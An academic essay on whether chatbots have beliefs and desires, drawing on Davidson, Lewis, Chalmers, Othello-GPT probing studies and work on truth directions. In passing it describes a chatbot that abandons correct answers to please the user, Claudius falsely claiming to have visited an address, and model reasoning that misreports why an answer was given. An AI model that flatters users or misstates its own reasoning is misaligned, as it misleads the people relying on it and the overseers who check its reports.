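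Chatbots' failures are also weaker evidence of mindlessness than they look. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son, saying "that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer after testers changed the story so that the mother had died in the crash. People make similar mistakes when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They often say "two", although the ark was Noah's. The error about "strawberry" has a simpler explanation. A model that receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" is more like someone with poor eyesight than someone who can't count.

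### Davidson's interpreter

A chess player who takes Dennett's intentional stance toward a chess computer already knows the rules and what the computer is for. The philosopher Donald Davidson, another interpretationist, asked what an interpreter could learn about a speaker with almost no such knowledge. He used the term *radical interpretation* for working out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings from evidence that presupposes none of them.

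A stranger speaks a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and she says "gorp". You could guess that "gorp" means "rabbit" if you knew she believed she had seen one, and you could infer that belief if you knew what the word meant. But you know neither, and she might instead mean "fox" and have mistaken the rabbit for one.

Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are largely consistent and, in the simplest cases, true and about the things that cause them. So you start by supposing that "gorp" means rabbit. If she also says it of hares, you can widen the meaning or decide that she confuses the two animals, whichever makes better sense of everything else she says and does. Any particular guess may be wrong, but Davidson thinks that nobody could interpret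 anyone without the principle. He also accepts that several complete interpretations may fit equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both describe the same temperatures.

The method assumes meaning is public. *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (Verheggen, 2018) quotes Davidson's view that there is no more to meaning than a suitably equipped person can learn and observe. Someone who thinks meaning depends on a hidden inner process will reject Davidson's conclusions about machines from the start.

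Davidson later added *triangulation*, which offers an explanation of why the stranger's word is about the rabbit rather than its other causes, such as the light the rabbit reflects or the pattern that light makes in her eyes. When two people respond to the same rabbit and to each other's responses, the rabbit is the point where the two chains of causes meet, much as surveyors locate a distant tower by sighting it from both ends of a line. Steven Michael James thinks the main purpose of the idea is to explain how anyone comes to have the concept of objective truth, and he reports that most commentators have found triangulation entirely unconvincing. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, argues that it does little to solve the problem Davidson designed it for. One difficulty is that the two people's responses have other causes in common, such as the front half of the rabbit.

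### Why typed answers aren't enough

In *Turing's test*, Davidson (1990) applied his view to machines. He simplified the test so that the judge questions only one hidden object and has to decide whether it is thinking. Davidson agrees that if the object keeps giving sensible answers in English, this can't be an accident, and knowledge of English and of the world must lie behind the answers. But the knowledge may be the programmer's. A programmer who knows what dogs are could give the machine rules that connect "dog" only with other words, such as "barks" and "animal". The judge sees only words, so he can't tell whether the machine itself connects any of them with things.

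Block wanted to look inside the machine, but Davidson thinks the judge needs to see how the machine's words depend on objects and events outside it that both of them can observe. He also thinks that meaning requires a suitable history. Suppose someone learned the word "dog" entirely from animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When he first meets a real dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to the other animals. A new machine with a camera and a program that makes it output "That's a dog" has no history with either kind of animal, so Davidson sees no reason to think the machine means anything by it.

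He therefore accepts the constitutive claim, that beliefs depend partly on interactions, and comes close to accepting the evidential claim, that we have to watch an agent to find out what it believes. We can usually infer a person's history of interactions, because we know how people learn to speak. With a machine, he says, we have to watch long enough to see some of its history or have someone tell us about it. Allowing someone to tell us weakens his support for the evidential claim, since a reliable record might replace some of the watching.

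Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, objects that a machine's lack of connections to the world limits what it can think about, not whether it can think. A brain that had always been in a vat couldn't think about Socrates, but Kuczynski argues that it could still do mathematics and understand what legs are for. This is a good reply to anyone who says that any thought requires contact with the world. It is weaker support for the claim that a chatbot thinks, since we readily grant thoughts to the brain in the vat partly because it is a brain.

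### Cameras, tools and long conversations

The strawberry exchange is an unusually easy case for Davidson's judge, because it is about a word on the screen. The user can replace the word with "blueberry", which has two r's, and see whether the answer changes. But the user can't tell from typed answers alone whether the chatbot connects "strawberry" with a red fruit or only with words such as "red", "jam" and "cream".

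A camera helps with this. Many chatbots now accept images, so the user can hold up a strawberry, swap it for a tomato without mentioning the change, and ask what is there. If the answer changes to match, the user has observed the kind of connection Davidson wanted. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe PaLM-E, a 2023 system that connected a language model to a robot arm and could pick out a bag of crisps from a counter on request. Tools can also create a shared world when there is no camera. When a coding agent reports that a test has failed, the user can run the same test.

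A long conversation with only more words of the same kind doesn't help much, because Davidson's judge could type for a year without seeing what the words are connected to. It helps more if the conversation keeps returning to things both sides can examine and each can correct the other about them.

The demand for a history is harder to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's internal activity about cats does go back to cats, because cats caused people to write the text it trained on. Davidson considered a similar idea, and accepted that knowledge of dogs would have played a role somewhere in a computer's history, but he argued that not every role would be enough. Training on photographs, or by trial and error with a robot arm, is closer to the way a child learns than training on text is. Davidson admitted that it was unclear exactly what kind of history different kinds of thought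 require, and how closely a thinking machine would have to resemble a person physically. A chatbot with a camera and tools can meet much of his demand for present interaction, but his account doesn't settle whether its training counts as the right kind of history.

### Are the chatbot's words meaningless?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions. They think language models can't have those intentions, and conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing.

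Hattiangadi and Schoubye spend most of their paper's opening defending the link between meaning and intention. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, and naturally takes her to be talking about the sports equipment. Yet most people would judge her statement false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention helps to determine what "bat" meant, even when her listeners have good reason to interpret it differently. They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous, because any string of letters could mean anything under some convention, and which convention a speaker is following depends on her intention. For example, "boot" can mean the storage space of a car in Britain, but it means footwear in Canada.

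The weak point is the claim that chatbots lack these intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it partly by arguing that models train only on text and so have no information about the things words refer to. This argument is weaker for models that also train on images. Cappelen and Dever conclude instead that chatbots do have intentions, based on what they do in conversation. We can't use the meaninglessness argument to find out whether chatbots have minds, because its second premise depends on the answer.

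A position between them is that the community that uses a word may give it its meaning, even when the speaker knows little about the thing it refers to. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the view that chatbots' outputs have meaning, and agrees with Cappelen and Dever's suspicion that traditional theories of language have assumptions about humans built into them. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that whether words have meaning is a separate question from whether the speaker has a mind. A person who reads French aloud from a phonetic script has a mind but may mean nothing by the French. A recorded announcement can inform passengers that a train is late, although the recording has no beliefs. Likewise, "There are three" could be a true sentence of English even if the chatbot believes nothing.

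### Does a chatbot act steadily enough to want anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. They are much less sure that the models behave consistently enough to have beliefs and desires. For an interpretationist, wanting something means being disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To find out what a system wants, we look for a result it keeps pursuing as circumstances change, using different means if necessary.

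Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing only text need not leave a chatbot with too few ways of acting, since a person who could only type might still make complicated plans. They cite a 2024 study of chatbots playing the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more after playing the recipient, while a version based on GPT-4 did not change its offers. The early version's result shows that earlier play can affect later play, but not what goal, if any, explains the change.

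Coding agents provide better evidence. They can break a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They vary their methods while working towards the same result, which is what an interpretationist looks for.

Goldstein and Levinstein have three reservations. The user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without any memory of the last, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. It seems too strict to rule out a goal because it came from someone else, since an employee can really want to fix a fault that a manager pointed out. The missing memory isn't decisive either, because people with severe amnesia still have beliefs, and some chatbots now save notes between conversations. The patchwork is more troubling, because if an observer finds a different goal for every phrasing of a request,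 the agent doesn't have the goal the observer was looking for.

They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so a chatbot that wants to win at chess today and to write a good poem tomorrow is two agents with different goals. The second is that the chatbot has a single steady goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it doesn't believe. They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet settle the question, and call for experiments on how chatbots' strategies in games change with the wording of the prompt.

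### Characters without an actor

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we treat a chatbot as playing a role. We can predict what Hamlet will do by considering what he believes and wants, without thinking that he exists. Similarly, we can predict a chatbot's next remark by considering the helpful assistant it plays. Shevlin notes that they offered this mainly as a useful way of talking and avoided strong claims about whether chatbots have mental states.

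Some odd chatbot behaviour makes good sense as role play. In 2025 Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small vending business in the company's offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". A character in a story about a shopkeeper might well say such a thing, whereas a belief that it owned a blazer would have had no connection with anything Claudius could do.

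Shevlin places role play between two other frameworks. One treats chatbots as mindless machines, so saying that they believe anything is both false and inappropriate. The other treats them as minimal cognitive agents, with states that resemble beliefs and desires to some degree. The role-play framework, in the strong form he considers, holds that talk of a chatbot's beliefs is useful but never literally true.

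His main objection to the strong form is that a role usually has an actor. An improviser's character sounds angry because the improviser intends it to. The strong form therefore has to explain why a chatbot's character behaves so much like someone with beliefs and intentions if nobody who has them is behind it. A defender can compare chatbots to a game that the Surrealists played, in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result often makes sense although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits models that have only learned to predict text, which drift from one voice to another. He thinks it suits modern assistants less well, because they keep to one character while they search the web, examine users' pictures and respond to new events. This consistency is a difficulty for the role-play view, but it doesn't prove that there is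 an actor, since training might have produced it without creating one.

If we treat chatbots as minimal agents, we don't have to choose between saying they have a full human mind and saying they have no mind at all. After the correction, the state behind "three" might guide everything the chatbot writes for the rest of the conversation and then vanish, which makes it like a belief in some ways but not others. Similarly, Grzankowski and colleagues think we can be justified in crediting a chatbot with beliefs in a lean, representationalist sense that requires no feelings or self-awareness.

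DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, thinks even this vocabulary misleads people. In DeVita's view, saying that a robot vacuum wants to clean the flat tells us nothing about how it works, and the words "belief" and "desire" bring in assumptions about the brains and psychology of living things. DeVita proposes neutral diagrams instead. A "B-state", which replaces belief, connects a query to a store of information and then to an output with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. A "D-state", which replaces desire, also ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal.

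The warning is reasonable, especially where users trust a chatbot because they think it cares about them. But the diagrams don't avoid the problem. To draw a D-state for the chatbot that changed its answer, we need to know whether its goal was to be accurate or to please the user, which is what we were trying to find out when we asked what it wanted.

### A changed belief or a changed role

The chatbot that replaced "two" with "three" may have changed its belief. It may instead have had no belief about the number and switched from playing a confident assistant to playing an apologetic one. Or it may have wanted to please the user all along and dropped "two" because the user seemed unhappy with it. Its words would be the same in all three cases.

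One way to make progress is to challenge a right answer. Suppose there are only two kinds of chatbot. A checker re-examines its answer after a challenge, and changes 90% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. A pleaser changes 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. If we begin by thinking the two equally likely, the exchange about "strawberry" raises the probability that we are dealing with a checker only to

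0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

Now the user asks about "blueberry", gets the right answer, two, and again types "Are you sure?" If the chatbot keeps its answer, the probability that it is a checker rises to

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 84%.

If the chatbot changes its answer, the probability falls to about 7%. The correction looked like a change of mind but provided almost no evidence, and learning anything required a different situation. This supports the half of the evidential claim about people who can only watch.

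The user can also see whether the chatbot acts on its new answer. If it says "three" but draws only two boxes when asked for one box per r, its actions don't match its words. If it answers "two" again in a new conversation, the result is harder to interpret. Someone who thinks each conversation is a separate agent can say that the new agent never had the other's belief. Someone who thinks the chatbot aims to please can say that it is telling this user something it doesn't believe. They can explain away almost any such inconsistency unless they commit in advance to what their view implies. A separate agent should at least be consistent within its own conversation, and a liar's false answers should serve some steady purpose.

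If a chatbot played the part of a careful checker in every possible situation, no series of conversations could reveal that it was only playing a part. An interpretationist would say that it isn't playing a part, because a chatbot that always acts as if it believes there are three r's does believe it. A representationalist would still ask whether an inner state that represents the three r's produced the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this question may be easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, though they still have much to learn about what its internal states do. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that current methods for finding beliefs inside models are too fragile, and that researchers need to ground those methods in what the models do.

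## The Othello network: reading beliefs from the inside

The best-known attempt to find something like a belief inside a network uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. One move can therefore change squares across the board, so knowing who placed a disc on a square is not enough to tell who holds that square now.

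In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. It received moves such as F5 and D6 as arbitrary tokens, and its only task was to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or any information about a board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't have done this by storing whole games, as Block's lookup table stores conversations. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a network trained without any games that began with one of them still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

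The network might work out the board position and then which moves it allows, or it might use many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. Either method would produce legal moves, so Li and colleagues looked inside the network.

### Reading the board and changing it

At each of its eight layers, Othello-GPT represents the game so far as a list of 512 numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from these numbers. To train one for the square E6, researchers run the network on many games, record the activations after each move and label each record with whether E6 held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Then they test the probe on records it hasn't seen. The probe receives only the activations, so if it is accurate, they must contain information about E6.

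The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight, adds up the results to get a score for each of the three answers, and picks the answer with the highest score. Li and colleagues found that linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. On the untrained network, it was wrong about 26% of the time.

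*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe may itself compute the board from a record of the moves that the network only passes along. The result from the untrained network is some evidence against this, because the probe did badly there even though that network's activations also carry some information about the moves. But a trained network's activations might record the moves much more clearly. And even if the board is in the activations, the network may not use it.

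Li and colleagues tested this by editing the board that the probe reads. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, and Black can play on the empty square only because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal. The researchers left the list of moves unchanged, adjusted the activations partway through the calculation until the probe reported a black disc in place of the white one, and let the network finish. If the network uses this board, it should no longer predict the move.

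They made 1,000 edits of this kind. For each one, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the legal moves missing from those predictions and the illegal moves among them. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are better evidence because the network can't have learned what to predict on such boards from its training games.

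The same technique can explain a single prediction. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how much less probable the predicted move became. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if its predictions followed players who were trying to win. So we can explain why the first network predicted a move by saying that its internal board had a white disc that the move would trap. That explanation includes the list of moves as input but no exchange with an opponent, and it gives little support to the explanatory claim, that a good explanation must cite the agent's interactions.

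### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white on the same network reached only 75%.

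A little arithmetic shows how both results can be true. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then

m × t = +1 if the disc is black, and −1 if it is white.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of m and t separates the cases where their product is +1 from those where it is −1. A nonlinear probe can separate them. So if the network stores m in a simple form, a linear probe will easily distinguish "mine" from "yours" but do badly on "black" and "white", even though m and t together determine the colour.

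The discovery also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of 512 numbers, taken from the probe, to the activations at each layer. The network made an average of 0.10 errors with these edits, compared with 2.72 without them.

Friedman and Duede treat the sensitivity to labels as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network. The warning is fair, because anyone who had stopped at the first linear probes would have concluded that the network had no simple code for the board. But the edits provide a check on projection. When researchers alter "mine" and "yours", the network's predictions change as they should. The task also calls for these categories, because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is.

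Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that doesn't use the whole board may be enough. Yet when the researchers edited the network's representation of the board in late games, the predictions still changed to match, with about 0.11 errors on average. The network seems to combine more than one way of finding legal moves.

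### How well the result has held up

A probe can score well because its answers are easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this with a guesser that had no access to the network. The guesser used which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but did not compute which discs had changed colour. It labelled 80% of squares correctly as black or white, while Garg's linear probe managed 74%, so that probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. For "mine" and "yours", the guesser was right 81% of the time and the linear probe 99%, so the probe closed more than nine-tenths of the gap between guessing and a perfect score.

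Other researchers have found the same kind of code in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and, without labelled examples, matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes of networks trained on chess moves succeed with "mine" and "yours" but fail with "white" and "black".

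In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two games at once. In one pair, the second game removed trapped discs instead of changing their colour. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in the second game almost as well as a probe trained on that game. In another pair, the rules were identical but the second game used scrambled names for the squares. The network had learned much the same board under both sets of names, although its codes for the two games looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After the researchers rotated one of them suitably, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random codes treated in the same way.

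The main doubt is how much the network relies on the board outside the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few labelled examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a network that generalises by position should give both sequences the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 on this test, and one trained from scratch scored 0.71. The pretrained one was also worse at treating different positions differently, scoring 0.62 against the other's 0.84. It tended to group together positions that allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were arranged differently.

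These results are compatible with the successful probes. The activations may encode the whole board, while further training mostly uses the part that determines which moves are legal. This is unsurprising, since the network was trained only to predict legal moves. But it means that a person who could see the board would learn many new things about it more easily than the network does.

The network's predictions also depend on its training data. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) cite earlier evidence that the network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings lead to the same board. The network trained on random games didn't have this fault. In their own experiments on the random-games network, they found that linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which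 rule an illegal move broke. They leave open whether the network uses this information.

### Lewis's Karl and Chalmers's thought log

A code for 64 squares is far from an account of everything a system believes and wants. The philosopher David Lewis took up Davidson's problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), which Chalmers quotes at length. Lewis gives the interpreter every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asks for Karl's attitudes as expressed both in Karl's language and in ours.

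Lewis's interpreter can use what happens inside Karl's head as well as his behaviour, which was all Davidson's interpreter had. Lewis acknowledged that this was a thought experiment, because nobody has such complete knowledge of a human brain. But researchers can record every weight and activation in an artificial network and rerun the same calculation as often as they like. Chalmers therefore thinks that a version of Lewis's problem has become a practical research task.

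He proposes building a *thought log*, a system that takes the computational facts about an AI, along with facts about its environment where they matter, and lists the AI's attitudes as they change. In his small example of a chess program, the log first records the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which others and what mechanism was responsible for each.

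Applied to Othello-GPT, such a log could list a judgement about each square after every move. It would list few goals, if any, because the network was trained to predict random legal moves, not to win, and none of the Othello probes was designed to detect a goal. Chalmers regards this as a general weakness of probing, which works for attitudes like belief but doesn't obviously extend to desires or intentions. The weakness is serious because a system that represents an earthquake may be expecting one or trying to cause one.

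He lists several other obstacles. A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes endlessly many things that follow from it, such as that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. The log would have to be limited to attitudes that are active at the time or important. Some attitudes might also depend on facts about programs that no general method can establish, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Above all, nobody has a complete theory of which inner states amount to which attitudes. Most existing theories appeal to the information a state carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. The Othello studies needed both probes and edits because probes test whether a state carries the information and edits test whether the system uses it.

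Training a probe also requires someone to supply the right answers. A short program can do that for Othello, but no such program exists for most of what a chatbot talks about. Each probe also detects only what its makers thought of in advance, whereas a useful log should be able to include an attitude nobody expected. Other techniques can find millions of features in a language model without anyone specifying them beforehand, but most of these seem to correspond to concepts such as Rwanda or the Golden Gate Bridge. A list of active concepts isn't enough to identify beliefs, since "kill" and "humans" would both appear on it whether the system was representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. In 2024 Feng and colleagues made some progress on this problem by training one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name went with which country, so that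 they could recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy."

Editing has problems too. Chalmers describes a language model that researchers altered to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like the effect of a new belief. But when given the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't supply the Eiffel Tower's name. A person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome could get from the tower to the city and from the city to the tower.

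Chalmers argues against relying on the reasoning that many models now write out in English before they answer. He says it often misreports why the model gave its answer and leaves out much of what influenced it. He expects work on thought logging to take decades. To avoid arguing first about whether machines have minds, he allows the log to contain "generalized" attitudes, which include even a thermostat's representation of the temperature and its goal of reaching 70 degrees. That is a sensible way to start the research, but a sceptic couldn't learn from such a log whether any of the attitudes were beliefs.

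### Four conditions for belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions that an inner state must meet to count as a belief, which Friedman and Duede summarise:

- *Accuracy*: the states are generally true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: they fit together logically, so that the system doesn't treat a statement and its negation as both true.
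- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state does the job across different subjects.
- *Use*: the system relies on the states in producing its output.

Othello-GPT does well on the first and last conditions. The probes for "mine" and "yours" are almost always right, and editing the activations they read changes the network's predictions. Its coherence depends on its training. The network trained on random games gives sensible predictions even for impossible boards, while the championship network can treat one position as two different ones. Uniformity is the hardest condition to apply, because the network was trained on only one subject. The closest substitute for a second subject is a new task about the same board, and Vafa and colleagues found that the network made little use of the board in such tasks. So the network has something like beliefs about the board while it is predicting moves, but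 they don't carry over well to other tasks.

Researchers can't build a separate probe for each thing a language model might believe, so many have looked for a single *truth direction*. This is a pattern in the activations that would distinguish statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, whatever their subject. The method is the same as for Othello. Researchers give the model statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record its activations, label each record true or false, and train a probe on the results.

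In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes of this kind on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the approach failed on negated ones. Negation is a good test because it reverses the truth of a sentence while hardly changing its words. A probe that has learned only that Paris and France belong together will classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. The states it detects fail the test of coherence, so they aren't beliefs.

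Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark got better results later that year with a linear probe. Garg has since compared their figures with those of a guesser that sees only the wording of each statement. On some sets of statements, the comparison shows that a high score means very little. If the statements are all of the form "sixty-one is larger than fifty-two", for example, the guesser reaches 99% just from which number words come first and second. It is more informative to train a probe on one set of statements and test it on another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two sizes of the language model Llama 2, where 50% is chance.

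| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, smaller model | Probe, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities, affirmative only | Cities, negated | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The first two rows are good evidence of uniformity. A probe trained on number comparisons also works on Spanish translations, even though the wording of the comparisons couldn't help it judge a translation. In the last two rows, the probes were trained on only one kind of statement, and some did worse than chance on a different kind.

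Work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests why. According to Friedman and Duede, they found two directions instead of one. The first separates true statements from false ones in general, and the second also depends on whether the statement is negated. A toy case shows how a probe could confuse them. Suppose two numbers in the activations matter:

| Statement | First number | Second number | Sum |
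|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| True, negated | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| False, negated | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements may add the numbers and classify a statement as true if the sum is positive. That rule would classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If researchers train the probe on both kinds, it has to rely on the first number, which works for both.

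Friedman and Duede think these models would be very different from us if they had a subspace of truth, with one direction that may go unused or serve only some cases. The difference looks smaller in the toy case, where the second number is positive whenever the sentence would be true without the word "not". Anyone who judges "Paris is not in France" has to consider whether Paris is in France, so it wouldn't be strange for a system to track the truth of both sentences.

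A harder problem is that in most sets of statements, the true ones are also the ones that experts believe and that sound reasonable, so a probe might be detecting one of those properties instead of truth. Researchers can use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular opinion, but they can't easily separate it from expert opinion because they rely on experts to label the statements.

Use is the most disputed of the four conditions for truth directions. Marks and Tegmark could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse, by altering its activations. But Goldstein and Levinstein, who argue that language models meet the main requirements of several leading theories of representation, find the evidence on use unclear. The Othello edits succeeded, and this could be checked because the rules determine exactly which moves should follow from a changed board. Edits to a chatbot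 are harder to judge, because no set of rules determines everything it should say if it believes, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

### Believing and accepting

Even a state that met all four conditions might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea of *acceptance*, which is treating something as settled in order to decide what to do. A defence lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. The assumption guides what she says, fits with everything else she says in court, covers many subjects and may well be true.

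We can tell what the lawyer believes by changing the situation. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what people accept varies with what is at stake. If the lawyer wouldn't trust the client with her own savings, she probably doesn't believe he is innocent of fraud. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are far too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. A probe that matches a model's activations to the labels "true" and "false" would give the same reading for both. They make a similar point about people with fragmented beliefs, who draw on different beliefs in different contexts.

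The objection is strong against any single reading. If a user asks a chatbot to continue a story in which Paris is the capital of Germany, a probe might indicate that the model treats this as true, but that reading wouldn't show whether it still does after the story ends. Researchers could, however, use the same probe during the story, after it, and in a conversation about travel plans, and compare the readings. Friedman and Duede accept that someone might design suitable data for this, though they consider it a research task in itself.

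The objection therefore only partly supports the evidential claim that nobody can find out an agent's beliefs without observing it interact across varied situations. It gives good reason to vary the situation but less reason to think that the agent must interact, because researchers could supply each situation as text and read the activations before the model replied. Varying the stakes is harder. A lawyer's savings matter to her, but a system has nothing at stake unless it wants something, and probes that detect beliefs don't yet detect goals.

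### What the discs are

The other objection is that a state's content may not be inside the system. *Externalism* is the view that what a state is about depends partly on the system's surroundings or history. The classic argument is Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its seas and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. When I think there is water in the ocean, my thought is about H₂O, while my twin's is about XYZ, although everything that seems relevant inside our heads is the same.

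Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to AI. In their example, a neural network called SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's connections and every step of the calculation, but neither answers her question. The same underlying program could have estimated people's political affiliation or favourite films if it had been trained on different examples. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of the network's causal history. They also think existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings and need adapting before we apply them to machines.

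Training history can also explain how a machine's state can be mistaken. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers raised its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. We can call this a misapplication of the feature only if there is a standard for applying it correctly. On theories like Dretske's, training supplies that standard by selecting the feature to represent the bridge.

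Externalism has the odd consequence that what Othello-GPT's states are about depends on where its training games came from. A program generated the 20 million random games, and no one placed discs on a board. If the network's states are about anything outside it, they are about positions in a simulated or abstract game. If the same lists of moves had come from a chemical process that happened to follow the rules of Othello, an identical network would, on this view, have states about molecules. A probe would give the same readings in both cases, and only our labels for them would differ.

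Chalmers offers three ways to deal with externalism. The first is to give the interpreter the relevant facts about the environment, where they are known. The second is to log only *narrow content*, which depends on the system's inner states alone. He thinks every mental state has narrow content as well as the wide kind Putnam described. The third is a compromise that uses descriptions. We could log a thought about water as a thought about the clear liquid found around here, which describes my thought and my twin's equally well.

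In the Othello case, narrow content would be something like "the thing at this position belongs to the player about to move, and will change sides if the opponent traps it". That is enough to predict and explain the network's moves, whether the things are discs or molecules. The experiment with scrambled names suggests that a network can share such structure across different inputs, though it doesn't show that the structure amounts to content. Narrow content is less useful to Lucie. If the log recorded only that she scored low on whatever the network had learned to measure, she still wouldn't know whether the bank had turned her down for her debts or her politics.

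Chalmers therefore denies the constitutive claim, that which belief lay behind an action depends partly on the agent's interactions, only for narrow content. The claim still stands for wide content, but even there the belief may depend on the source of the training data rather than on any exchange the network took part in, since Othello-GPT learned from finished games and never played one. Externalism also doesn't require us to watch the system at work. Lucie could find out what her score measures from the bank's records of how it trained the network. The Othello researchers, likewise, labelled the activations for their probes by working out each board from the rules, which they already knew.

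## The rhyming couplet: can an intention be found without watching the agent in many situations?

The Othello probes could read the positions of discs, but they weren't designed to detect a goal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) came closer to finding one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

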